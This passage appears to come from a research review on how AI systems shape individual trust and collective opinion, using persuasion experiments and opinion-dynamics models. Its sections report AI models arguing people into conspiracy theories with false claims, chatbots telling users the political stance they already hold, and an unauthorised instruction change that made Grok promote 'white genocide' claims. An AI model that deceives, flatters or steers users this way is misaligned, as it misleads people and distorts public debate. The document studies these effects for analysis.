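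*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 360 participants in the analysis, in which people chose their adviser. Some experiments used the dots task, and others asked when historical events had happened. When one adviser was more accurate and the other more agreeable, participants who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, their preferences varied widely. Some people can evidently tell good advice from bad without feedback, so the agreement rule is too pessimistic for them.

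None of these experiments involved real AI systems. All the questions had correct answers, and participants presumably did not care about the topics. On a political question, people have no correct answer to check an adviser against and more reason to welcome agreement, so the effect of agreement on trust could well be larger.

### Trust in AI systems

New users have no track record to judge a chatbot by, yet most don't seem to start out distrusting it. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had 200 Hebrew speakers discuss five policy questions with a partner or read a partner's written opinions. Participants knew in advance whether the partner was a person or an AI system. In conversation, they changed their answers on 19.2% of questions with an AI partner and 23.6% with a human one. With written opinions, they changed 18.4% for an AI partner and 21.2% for a human one.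 Neither difference was statistically significant.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label, because the AI and human partners wrote different things. Participants could have discounted the AI system for being a machine and still changed their opinions about as much because its arguments were better. Separating the two effects requires giving people the same text under different labels. Each condition also had only 50 participants, so a modest penalty for the AI label could have gone undetected.

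How an AI system presents its answers matters even when the system has no track record. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and debatable opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response and judged them again. The researchers varied how detailed the response was and how confident it sounded, and gave participants no feedback.

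Detailed responses, with more facts, statistics and citations, moved beliefs 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. Compared with a hesitant tone, with words like "might", a neutral tone added 5.8 points and a highly confident one added 3.4. The neutral tone also made people more likely to switch sides, but the highly confident tone did not, so an AI system apparently gains little persuasive power from sounding certain rather than neutral.

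In a reputation-weighted model, a source's weight depends on its past answers, but in this experiment part of the weight came from the style of the current answer. Relying on style can be reasonable, since detail can be a sign of knowledge and an honest source would sound hesitant when unsure. But style is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and a language model can produce statistics or a confident tone whether or not it is right. The researchers had the model rewrite the same content at each level of confidence, so the tone carried no information.

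Participants moved less when they started with stronger beliefs, as the Bayesian model predicts for a listener with a small σ. They also moved slightly more as the session went on, by about 0.15 points per question, or roughly 3.5 points over 24 questions. Trust might have grown without feedback, particularly since the AI's factual answers were always correct and some participants would have recognised this. Alternatively, participants may have become tired and started to defer.

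### Trust after being misled

The conspiracy experiments test more directly whether trust depends on accuracy. Costello and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted generative AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after their conversations. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.37 points among people whom the model had argued out of a theory and by 0.52 among people whom it had argued into one. Of the model's main checkable claims, 26.5% were false when it argued people into a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued them out of one.

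The difference between the groups is small and uncertain. In the second experiment it was about the same size but not statistically significant, and in an analysis that pooled conversations from all four experiments, trust was slightly higher after arguments against the theories. The increase in both groups matters more. Even participants who had just heard many false claims trusted AI more than before. They gave these ratings before the researchers told them that the model had misled them, so the experiment does not show how much discovering the deception would have reduced their trust.

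Agreement probably helped raise trust. Costello and colleagues suggest that a model arguing for a theory affirmed the judgement of participants who already found it partly believable, while one arguing against it challenged them. In the first experiment, participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. But trust also rose when the model disagreed with them, so the agreement rule can't fully explain the increase. A fluent, well-informed conversation may raise trust whichever side it supports. The dishonest advisers described earlier also kept a reputation for being helpful, presumably because people couldn't compare their advice with what an honest adviser would have recommended.

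Higher trust in AI could make the next conversation more persuasive. Participants moved about 5.4 points further for each additional standard deviation of trust. Being argued into a theory raised trust by about a third of a standard deviation, so the next conversation would move the same person nearly two points further if trust causes the larger shifts. It may not, since people who trust AI more could differ in other ways, such as being easier to persuade in general.

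### Whether trust is earned, and whether it carries over

Trust protects users in the way the models suggest only if it rises when an AI system is right and falls when the system is wrong. The experiments with human-voiced advisers show that people can adjust their trust this way when they see the outcomes. Users of AI systems see some outcomes, such as whether a program runs or a recipe works. The smaller belief shifts among frequent AI users in the conspiracy experiments may mean that people become somewhat more cautious with experience.

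Users receive almost no feedback of this kind on contested political questions, and medical or financial advice may take years to prove right or wrong. Trust in these areas is mostly not earned in the sense the models require. It seems to depend on agreement, detail and tone, all of which a developer can adjust without making the system more accurate. Limits on the size of opinion shifts also looked most defensible on contested political questions, so a developer can't rely on users' trust as a substitute for a limit there.

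A user might still carry trust over from subjects where the AI system has earned it to subjects where it hasn't. Suppose someone keeps a single trust score for a chatbot and watches it answer twenty programming questions correctly. At α = 0.1, their trust rises from 0.5 to 0.94, so they give the chatbot almost full weight when the conversation turns to immigration. False claims about immigration don't lower the score, because the user never learns they are false. If the user kept a separate score for each subject, the chatbot's score on immigration would still be 0.5.

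The simulations by Douven and Kriegeskorte use a single reputation score across history, science, sport and three other subjects. This is reasonable if people who know a lot about one subject tend to know a lot about others. It is less reasonable for an AI system that writes excellent code but has instructions to favour one side of a political question, because its skill at coding is no evidence of its honesty on that question.

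There is little direct evidence on which kind of score people keep. A single conversation about one conspiracy theory changed participants' reported trust in generative AI as a whole, which suggests that they generalise readily. But participants were asked about AI in general, so their answers could not have shown trust confined to one subject. Wu and colleagues mixed factual and opinion questions in the same session but did not report whether the AI system's influence grew on the opinion questions in particular.

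A better experiment would first give two groups factual questions with feedback, one group using an accurate chatbot and the other an unreliable one. Both groups would then read the same argument about a policy from their chatbot. If the first group's opinions moved further toward the argument, trust would have carried over from a subject where the chatbot had earned it to one where it had not.

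## One AI system consulted by a whole population

An AI system consulted by millions of people influences each of them directly and also changes the opinions they hear from one another. How far the population's opinions shift depends partly on whether the system has its own position or adopts one from the people it influences.

### A source with a fixed position

Suppose an AI system gives the same opinion on a question in every answer, and everyone in a country gives it a weight of β = 0.02 a day, about the equivalent of one conversation from the conspiracy experiments every two weeks. If people have no anchor, the gap between their opinions and the system's shrinks by 2% each day. It halves in 35 days and shrinks by 99.9% in a year. Conversations between people do not slow this down, because everyone they talk to is also moving toward the system's opinion.

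An anchor keeps opinions from moving all the way to the system's position. With λ = 0.1 a day, the earlier formula β/(λ + β) gives 0.02/0.12, so opinions close only one sixth of the gap. If everyone starts at 0.4 and the system states 0.8, they settle at 0.467. But an anchor of 0.1 a day is probably too strong, because GPT-4o's effect faded over its first month at a rate that implies a λ of only about 0.03 a day. With that anchor, opinions close 40% of the gap and settle at 0.56.

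The system also shifts the opinions of people who never use it. Suppose only half the population uses it, λ is again 0.1, and everyone spreads the rest of their weight evenly over the whole population. Users settle at 0.440 and non-users at 0.433. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a difference of only 0.007 and could easily conclude that the system had almost no effect, although it had shifted both groups by more than 0.03.

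### When a stronger source wins fewer followers

As with reputation, giving a fixed source more weight can reduce its number of followers when people have a confidence bound. *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) simulates 50 people with evenly spaced opinions and a group of 1 to 50 radicals who always stay at 0.9. The same equations describe a single charismatic leader whose opinion counts up to 50 times as much as an ordinary person's, which is the closer analogy to a widely trusted AI system.

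For some values of ε, each increase in the source's strength slightly reduced the number of people who ended at 0.9. For others, nobody ended there when the source was weak, everybody did when it was somewhat stronger, and some no longer did when it was stronger still.

An example with two people shows why. Suppose their opinions start at 0.55 and 0.72, with ε = 0.2 and a source at 0.9. The source is at first more than ε away from the person at 0.55, so it can't influence them directly. They can reach it only if the person at 0.72 first draws them closer.

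| Strength of the source | Opinions after one round | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 1 person | 0.635 and 0.723 | Both at 0.9 |
| Counts as 10 people | 0.635 and 0.856 | One at 0.635, one at 0.9 |

The strong source pulls its nearest listener away too fast for the other person to follow, as the high-reputation member did in the earlier group of five. In this example, a source that counts as up to six people persuades both listeners, and one that counts as seven or more persuades only one.

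Hegselmann also let people's confidence bounds change by averaging, as their opinions do. The source has a bound of zero, so contact with it makes people less open to other views. A complete takeover then required much wider initial bounds.

These results come from one run per setting, always with the same regular starting opinions, and Hegselmann warns that this regularity may hide important effects. Simulations of rival opinion leaders by Chen and colleagues give similar results. But the effect depends on people ignoring views far from their own. If they average all views instead, a stronger source brings them to its opinion faster, so a developer can't count on a very influential system's influence to be self-limiting.

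*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) presents an early bounded-confidence model that includes a language model, whose opinion is also fixed. It divides people into those who ignore the language model, those who rely on it partly and those who adopt its opinion. Those who rely on it partly average its opinion with their neighbours', but only if it is within ε of their own. When everyone relied on it partly, final opinions were 38.6% more spread out than when nobody used it, and when everyone relied on it fully, there was no spread.

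Li and colleagues seem too generous in presenting the first result as a gain in diversity and as evidence for using language models sensibly. Their measure is the standard deviation of opinions, which also rises when a fixed source holds one cluster at its own position while everybody else gathers somewhere else, and which would be very high in a population split into two hostile camps.

### An oracle that reports the average opinion

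A chatbot learns much of what it says from people, so a fixed position is only one way to model it. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI oracle that has no access to the truth and reports the average opinion of the community. Each person's next opinion is

x(t+1) = β O(t) + (1 − β)[γτ + (1 − γ) × the average opinion within ε],

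where O(t) is the oracle's answer, τ is the true value and γ is the weight of any evidence the person has about it. (Rodrigo writes α for γ.) The oracle's answer is always one round out of date. The simulations had 500 people with random starting opinions and a true value of 0.8.

In some runs people always heeded the oracle, and in others they heeded it only when its answer was within ε of their own opinion. When nobody had any evidence about the truth, people who always heeded the oracle converged on about 0.5, the average starting opinion, even if they gave it a weight of only 0.01. With the ε limit, they usually stayed in separate clusters.

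The earlier group of five shows how such a small weight can be enough. When ε = 0.15, the group splits into clusters at 0.2 and 0.65, and the average of the five opinions is 0.38. An oracle that everyone heeds with β = 0.01 moves each cluster 1% of the way to 0.38 each round. After 110 rounds the clusters are less than 0.15 apart, and they merge. If people heed the oracle only when its answer is within ε of their own opinion, it has no effect, because 0.38 is out of range for both clusters.

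The simulations contradicted two of the four expectations that Rodrigo had recorded in advance. One was that an oracle would help people reach the truth sooner if everyone had some evidence about it. Everyone eventually reached the truth, 0.8, but an oracle that they always heeded could delay them considerably, especially when they gave little weight to the evidence and a lot to the oracle. They first gathered around the oracle's answer and then moved slowly towards the truth together.

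In the formula, an oracle delays learning because it reduces the weight of the evidence and repeats the previous round's error. Suppose a community agrees on a wrong answer and gives the evidence a weight of 0.01. Without an oracle, it halves its distance from the truth in 69 rounds. With an oracle at β = 0.32, the evidence carries only 68% of its former weight, and halving the distance takes about 134 rounds.

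An oracle was more useful when only some people had evidence. Without one, giving more weight to their evidence could make the informed worse at spreading the truth, because they converged on the true value of 0.8 so quickly that their opinions were soon too far from everyone else's to influence them. Hegselmann's strong source lost its followers for the same reason. An oracle that everyone heeds keeps the two groups connected. In one example, the whole community reached the truth even though only 5% of people had evidence.

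Rodrigo concludes that this works if people give the oracle enough weight. But the equations imply that any positive weight is eventually enough, as long as everyone always listens to the oracle and somebody has evidence. The simulations stopped once no opinion moved by more than 0.0001 in a round, which may have ended some of the slowest cases too early.

Rodrigo also expected, wrongly, that an oracle trained to average only the informed people's opinions would do more good than one that averaged everybody's. The oracle became more accurate, but people's final opinions were about equally far from the truth either way. Comparing final opinions leaves out speed, though. If 5% of people are informed, an oracle trained only on them initially pulls everyone else towards their opinions twenty times as strongly as one trained on everybody. In a debate with a deadline, such as one before an election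 or during an epidemic, that could matter more than where opinions would eventually settle.

### An AI system that learns from the opinions it shapes

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a case between the fixed source and the oracle. It treats an AI model as an external "stubborn agent" that pulls users towards a target, but the target moves as the model follows the users' past views, unlike a Friedkin-Johnsen anchor, which stays fixed.

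Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, worked out where a loop of this kind leads. They add an AI aggregator to the DeGroot rule:

x(t+1) = (1 − β) W x(t) + β a(t)

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) q x(t).

Here a(t) is the aggregator's answer. The list q contains its training weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each person's opinion counts in the data. ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old answer that the aggregator keeps in each round, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person's starting opinion is an independent, unbiased signal about the truth. The aggregator takes its first answer from these opinions, before anyone has talked.

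Everyone eventually agrees, and so does the aggregator. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this consensus with the plain average of the starting signals, which is the best anyone could do with the information, and call the difference the learning gap. Their first theorem gives the consensus as

(q + zW) x(0) / (1 + the sum of the entries of z),

with z = (1 − ρ) q [I − (I − B)W]⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and B is a diagonal matrix of the weights β, which may differ between people. The inverse adds up influence along every chain of conversations: the people the aggregator learns from, the people they listen to, and so on. Each step counts for less, because people leave only 1 − β of their weight for one another.

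### Two islands

The formula is easier to follow with two groups, which Acemoglu and colleagues call islands. Suppose the majority island has twice as many people as the minority (π = 2), and links within an island are five times as likely as links between islands (h = 5). On average, a majority member then gives 10/11 of their weight to the majority and 1/11 to the minority, while a minority member gives 2/7 to the majority and 5/7 to the minority.

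The majority makes up two thirds of the population, so its share of the consensus should be 0.667. Without AI, the share v has to satisfy

v × 1/11 = (1 − v) × 2/7,

which gives 22/29, or 0.759. The majority has too much influence because its members mostly hear one another, while the minority hears a good deal from the majority.

Now suppose everyone gives an aggregator a weight of β = 0.2, and ρ = 0.5. If its training weights are split equally between the islands, z comes to 1.639 for the majority and 0.861 for the minority. The majority's entry in zW is

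1.639 × 10/11 + 0.861 × 2/7 = 1.736,

and its share of the consensus is (0.5 + 1.736)/3.5 = 0.639. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Training weight on the majority | Majority's share of the consensus |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 |
| 0.5 | 0.639 |
| 0.56 | 0.667 |
| 2/3, in proportion to population | 0.716 |
| 0.9 | 0.824 |

Proportional training helps but doesn't fully correct the imbalance, because the aggregator keeps learning from opinions that the majority has already influenced. With 90% of the weight on the majority, AI makes things worse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it always does so when the majority's training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1), which is 0.8 here. This threshold is also the largest share the majority could reach without AI if the islands were almost completely separate.

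Deliberately favouring the minority isn't a reliable remedy either. If the islands mix freely, the majority's share is already right, so any adjustment makes it wrong. If they hardly mix, favouring the minority can overcorrect. When people give the aggregator little weight, favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of separation.

These errors in the weights matter more when the islands differ systematically than when they differ only by chance. For the earlier group of 1,000 people with independent errors, a majority share of 0.824 raises the typical error only from 0.0063 to 0.0067, since each island's average is already close to the truth. But if the majority averages 0.6 and the minority 0.3, the consensus should be 0.5, and the aggregator trained mostly on the majority brings it to 0.547. On a political question, the main problem with this shift is not lost accuracy but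 that each person in the minority has less say in the outcome than each person in the majority.

### How fast the system should update

To choose the training weight of 0.56, a developer would have to know who talks to whom and how much each group relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights improve on the outcome without AI for every pattern of reliance and across a wide range of separation between the islands. Their main theorem establishes a threshold for ρ. Below the threshold, where the aggregator updates fast, practically no training weights do this, but above it a range of weights does.

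The table shows how this happens with the two islands, still with π = 2 and h = 5. It lists which training weights on the majority produce a smaller learning gap than having no AI. The last two rows are limiting cases, in which one island adopts the aggregator's answers outright and the other ignores them.

| Who relies on the aggregator | Fast updating (ρ = 0.5) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
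| Everyone, with β = 0.2 | 0.36 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Only the minority, completely | 0.25 to 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| Only the majority, completely | 0.61 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.77 |

No training weight works in both limiting cases when updating is fast, but when updating is slow, any weight from 0.58 to 0.72, including the proportional weight of 2/3, works in all three rows.

Slow updating helps because it preserves the aggregator's first answer, which is an average of many people's independent signals. When everyone gives the aggregator the same weight, the long-run influence of that first answer is β/(β + 1 − ρ). With β = 0.2, this is 0.29 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.80 at ρ = 0.95. Such a large influence would normally violate the Golub-Jackson condition for a large group to learn the truth, but here the errors in people's signals can still cancel because the first answer averages them.

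The advantage would disappear if the aggregator arrived late. After ten rounds of conversation without AI, the majority's signals already have a share of 0.761 in the average opinion on one island and 0.752 on the other. Everything that follows is an average of these opinions, so the final share must lie between those figures, whatever the training weights or updating speed. Real language models learn from text that people wrote after much discussion, which looks more like this case. The theorem is a good reason to worry about rapid retraining on AI-influenced text, but it only weakly supports the expectation that slow retraining would undo existing distortions.

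### One global system or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones that each specialise in a topic, as a local newspaper might. The majority now has first-hand information about topic 1 and the minority about topic 2. The true value is 1 for both topics, and people start at 0 on the topic they know nothing about.

A local aggregator trains only on the island that is informed about its topic, while a global one applies the same training weights to both. For the islands above, with β = 0.2 for everyone and ρ = 0.5, the results are as follows. (The original model also assumes that each island relies more on its own aggregator than the other island does.)

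| | Consensus on topic 1 | Consensus on topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| Global aggregator with equal weights | 0.639 | 0.361 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.870 | 0.593 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always give better results than no AI on both topics, and that replacing them with a global aggregator always makes results worse on at least one topic. Giving the majority more weight in training improves results on topic 1 but worsens them on topic 2, so no single weight suits both.

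The comparison favours local aggregators because somebody has already matched each topic to the people who know about it. It also counts an uninformed person's 0 as an opinion. A global system that could distinguish ignorance from disagreement, or weight people differently by topic, might do just as well. The practical lesson is probably to choose training data topic by topic, which a developer can do within one large model.

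This result is compatible with Rodrigo's finding that training on informed people made little difference to final opinions, because the two models introduce evidence at different times. In Rodrigo's model, informed people receive new evidence every round, so evidence about the truth keeps entering the discussion even if the oracle's output doesn't reflect it. In the aggregator model, all the information arrives at the start, and whatever the averaging underweights stays underweighted. Training data should therefore matter most when new evidence is scarce.

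### AI that edits what people write to each other

An AI system can also influence a population without stating a position to anyone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that rewrite or explain people's posts. Nine language models from five families drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored how strongly each text favoured or opposed its topic.

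When Google's Gemma 3 edited posts on six topics to improve them, including feminism and climate change, it moved them towards support on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly behaved similarly. These shifts are hard to predict from the opinions a model gives when asked. The models expressed positive opinions about atheism but tended to make posts about it more negative. No human readers checked the classifiers' scores, so the sizes of the shifts are less certain than the fact that they occurred.

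To see what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues put an editing function f into the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W f(x(t)).

In the simplest version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, so each edit moves a post a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a neutral point ν. Multiplying this out gives

x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ)m W x(t) + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν.

The last term has the same form as a source that always states ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network. Its weight is β = (1 − λ)(1 − m). If everyone has the same anchor and receives as much total weight from others as they give, the average opinion moves β/(λ + β) of the way towards ν. This is the same formula as for the fixed source, although here nobody has asked the system for its opinion.

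Suppose people's opinions average 0.4, the neutral point is 0.8, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way to the neutral point, so a typical post shifts by 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the population's average eventually shifts by 0.19, nearly five times as much. With λ = 0.3 it shifts by 0.076, and with λ = 0.6 by only 0.025, which is less than the edit. In general, the network amplifies the bias when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ.

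Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with invented starting opinions and an editing function measured from Gemma 3's edits. When 60% of users had the model edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit. The effect was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the smaller side.

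The amplification is plausible, but its size depends on people accepting the edits and readers taking the edited posts at face value. Readers who know that an AI system polished a post might discount its enthusiasm. The model also applies the edit in every round, as if people kept posting about the same topic. Most people don't, so the simulated shift is better read as an upper range for heavy posters than as a forecast for a platform.

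Platforms can change the direction of the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave xAI's model Grok the published instructions for X's "Explain this post" feature and had it explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims supported the post's stance in 35% of cases for pro-choice posts and in a majority for pro-life posts. The difference came mainly from one guideline to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and another language model classified the claims, so the test may not describe what X users see today. But it shows that one sentence in a system's instructions can matter as much as its training.

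### What depends on the assumptions

The results of these models depend most on whether people heed a source whose opinion is far from their own. If people always give it some weight, even a weak oracle can unite a divided community, and a stronger fixed source moves people faster. If they ignore it once the gap exceeds ε, the oracle often has little effect, and a stronger source may lose followers. The experiments by Takács and colleagues, and those with AI persuaders, give little support to a firm cut-off, so the results without one are the safer basis for planning.

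People reach complete agreement only if they have no anchors or if everyone receives evidence about the same truth. Without either condition, an AI system that reports the average opinion can't unite them. If people otherwise keep to their own views, each moves β/(λ + β) of the way towards the average, or one sixth in the first example. The average stays the same and the range of opinions shrinks by a sixth. Some loss of variety is therefore a more robust prediction than the single shared opinion in the oracle and aggregator models.

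The ratio β/(λ + β) also applies whether the AI system is a chatbot that states a view or an editor that only adjusts other people's posts. With balanced influence and equal anchors, the average shift doesn't depend on who talks to whom. The network still affects who moves most and how quickly, and it also affects the average shift when some people are much more influential than others.

These models mostly assume a single AI system, but real users can choose among several. If half the population used a system that stated 0.8 and the other half used one that stated 0.2, the average opinion of people who started around 0.5 would change little. Competition helps much less if the systems lean the same way. The AI models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested came from different companies but had broadly similar editing biases, perhaps because they learned from much of the same internet text. If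 five systems share a bias, a population that uses all five could behave almost as if it used one.

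## How influence from an AI system differs from influence between people

Bounded-confidence and reputation-weighted models originally described how people exchange opinions. They make at least six assumptions about that exchange, and none fits a conversation with an AI system well. The table lists each assumption and the change it would require in the single-user rule, x(t+1) = λx(0) + βs + (1 − λ − β)x(t).

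| | Assumption about people | Change to the rule for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Both people in a conversation can move | s moves towards the user |
| Sincerity | People state the opinion they hold | s can differ from user to user |
| Independence | Different people make different errors | Every user hears the same error in s |
| Identity | A source stays the same after earning its reputation | β may reflect the record of an earlier system |
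| Exposure | People meet at random or in every round | β applies only when the subject comes up |
| Form | People hear a number | New evidence replaces the pull towards s |

### Reciprocity

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, two people whose opinions differ by less than ε both move towards each other's opinion. Most of the AI systems modelled so far have a fixed opinion instead, but real chatbots do shift towards their users' opinions.

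In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 US adults and gave each one of 50 controversial topics. One group read a written statement opposing their view. A second group debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to oppose them. A third did the same with a version that also had information about the participant's background and opinions. The researchers then had the chatbot rate its own agreement with the topic, based on the conversation. The table gives average changes on a five-point scale, ignoring direction.

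| Condition | Change in people | Change in chatbot | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 0.75 | none | | |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

The differences between the three groups of people were small enough to be due to chance, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. But their figures for the gap between participants and chatbot imply a larger effect. With the standard chatbot, the gap closed by 1.75 points. The chatbot's movement accounts for at most 1.19 of these, so participants must have moved at least 0.56 points towards it on average. That is 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1, about as much as in the larger persuasion experiments. Still, the chatbot moved further than the participants, who underestimated how much the gap had closed.

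To include this in the model, let η be the fraction of the gap that the AI system closes in each exchange:

s(t+1) = s(t) + η[x(t) − s(t)].

Without an anchor, the user now moves only β/(β + η) of the way to the system's original position. The chatbot in the experiment moved about twice as far as the people did, so suppose β = 0.1 and η = 0.2. A user at 0.4 who hears a system that starts at 0.8 ends at about 0.53. If the system's position were fixed, the same user would eventually reach 0.8.

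Drift of this kind can also get around a confidence bound. A user with a bound of ε = 0.3 ignores a system that stays at 0.8. If the system drifts towards the user instead, it reaches 0.656 after two exchanges, which is within the bound, and then pulls the user up to about 0.485. This can happen without anyone planning the small steps described earlier.

A chatbot can shift a user's opinion even by agreeing with it. Suppose a user whose opinion is 0.7 gives a weight of 0.3 to friends whose opinion is 0.4, and so moves to 0.61 in the next round. If a chatbot that repeats the user's own view takes 0.1 of that weight, leaving the friends with 0.2, the user moves only to 0.64. The chatbot has made the user's opinion 0.03 higher than it would otherwise have been, without disagreeing with them. A cap on the distance between the system's position and the user's would not prevent this, because that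 distance is zero.

### Sincerity

In the standard models, people state the opinions they hold, so the distance between two people's stated opinions depends on what they believe. An AI system can state any position to any user, so the distance between its stated position and the user's opinion depends on how its developer trained and instructed it.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six companies. In most of them, a simulated user revealed their views on a topic through small talk, asked a direct question about it and pressed twice for an answer. On the abortion scale, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. OpenAI's GPT averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users, 4.82 with strongly conservative users and 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing. DeepSeek's answers ranged from 8.21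 to 0.09, although it took a position only about a quarter of the time. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking.

Suppose the strongly liberal user is at 1, the strongly conservative user is at 0, and both give GPT a weight of 0.25. If GPT gave both of them 0.679, the answer it gives a user it knows nothing about, the liberal user would move by 0.08 and the conservative user by 0.17. With the tailored answers, they move by 0.04 and 0.12. Tailoring therefore reduces both shifts, but the conservative user now moves three times as far as the liberal one instead of about twice as far.

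It also complicates the earlier sincerity constraint, which keeps a source within h of its true position. A developer could treat a system's answer to an unknown user as its true position, but on abortion, the other five systems declined to take a position with such users at least 98% of the time. The wording of a question can matter too, since every model in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed its stance on at least one topic when the researchers paraphrased the question.

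### Independence

In Golub and Jackson's model, large groups learn the truth because people's errors are independent and cancel in the average. People who consult the same AI system all take on some of the same error, which averaging does not remove.

Suppose 1,000 people have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each gives an AI system a weight of 0.25. The system's typical error is 0.1, half of theirs.

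| | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| Everyone uses the same system | 0.152 | 0.025 |
| Ten systems with independent errors | 0.152 | 0.009 |
| Ten systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 | 0.152 | 0.021 |

When one AI system influences everyone, each person becomes more accurate, but the group's average becomes four times less accurate. Spreading people over ten systems prevents most of this loss if the systems' errors are independent, but very little of it if the errors are strongly correlated.

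Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

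In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found an even higher rate among 15 newer models, which chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If each model had been right about 75% of the time and their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 98%.

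Differences in question difficulty may explain some of this agreement. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two unrelated models will agree more than their accuracy predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. When they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a misconception that every model shared would look like a hard question. The cause makes little difference to users, who hear the same wrong answer either way. It does matter when comparing models with people, because hard questions also mislead people in similar ways, and human errors are never fully independent.

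Political questions have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can measure only whether AI systems agree with each other. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations from three companies score 40 actions by recent US presidents, twice a day for 30 days. Pairs of configurations disagreed about whether an action was good or bad for the country in only 4.3% of comparisons. All five gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones. Three of the five were Anthropic models, which makes the agreement less surprising, but Google's and Mistral's chatbots produced the same ranking.

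Models' defaults differ more in other settings. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues in the Swedish election. GPT gave mainly neutral responses on 77 of them, while Grok mainly supported the proposition on 50.

The evidence on open-ended writing is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' responses to the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replied that responses to the same request look similar on this measure even when they express different ideas. It found some similarity beyond this effect, but found no human responses to compare it with.

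A developer setting a limit on persuasion should probably assume that other companies' systems will cancel only part of its own system's errors. The correlation of 0.6 in the table is only an illustration, because the agreement rates don't convert directly into a correlation.

### Identity

Reputation weighting depends on a source still having the qualities that earned it trust. People attach their trust in an AI system to a product name, but the operator can change the model or its instructions overnight and keep the name.

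Vasilyev found three such changes in 30 days. After Mistral moved the account to a new interface, where the main visible sign of a change was a renamed option, its chatbot's average confidence in its judgements of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the judgements became milder. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgements on five days in September 2026, although neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself showed any sign of a change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also reports dramatic changes in behaviour between tests in August and October, although the interface and version name were the same.

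Changes to an AI system can also be political. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) covers a more extreme case, in which an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions led to responses about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process.

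The earlier trust rule shows how long an old reputation can last. After twenty right answers, a user's trust is 0.94. Suppose the operator then replaces the system with one that is right only half the time. A user who checks every answer will need about 15 more answers, on average, before their trust falls below 0.6. A user who can check only a tenth of the answers will need about 150, and one who can't check any will never lower their trust.

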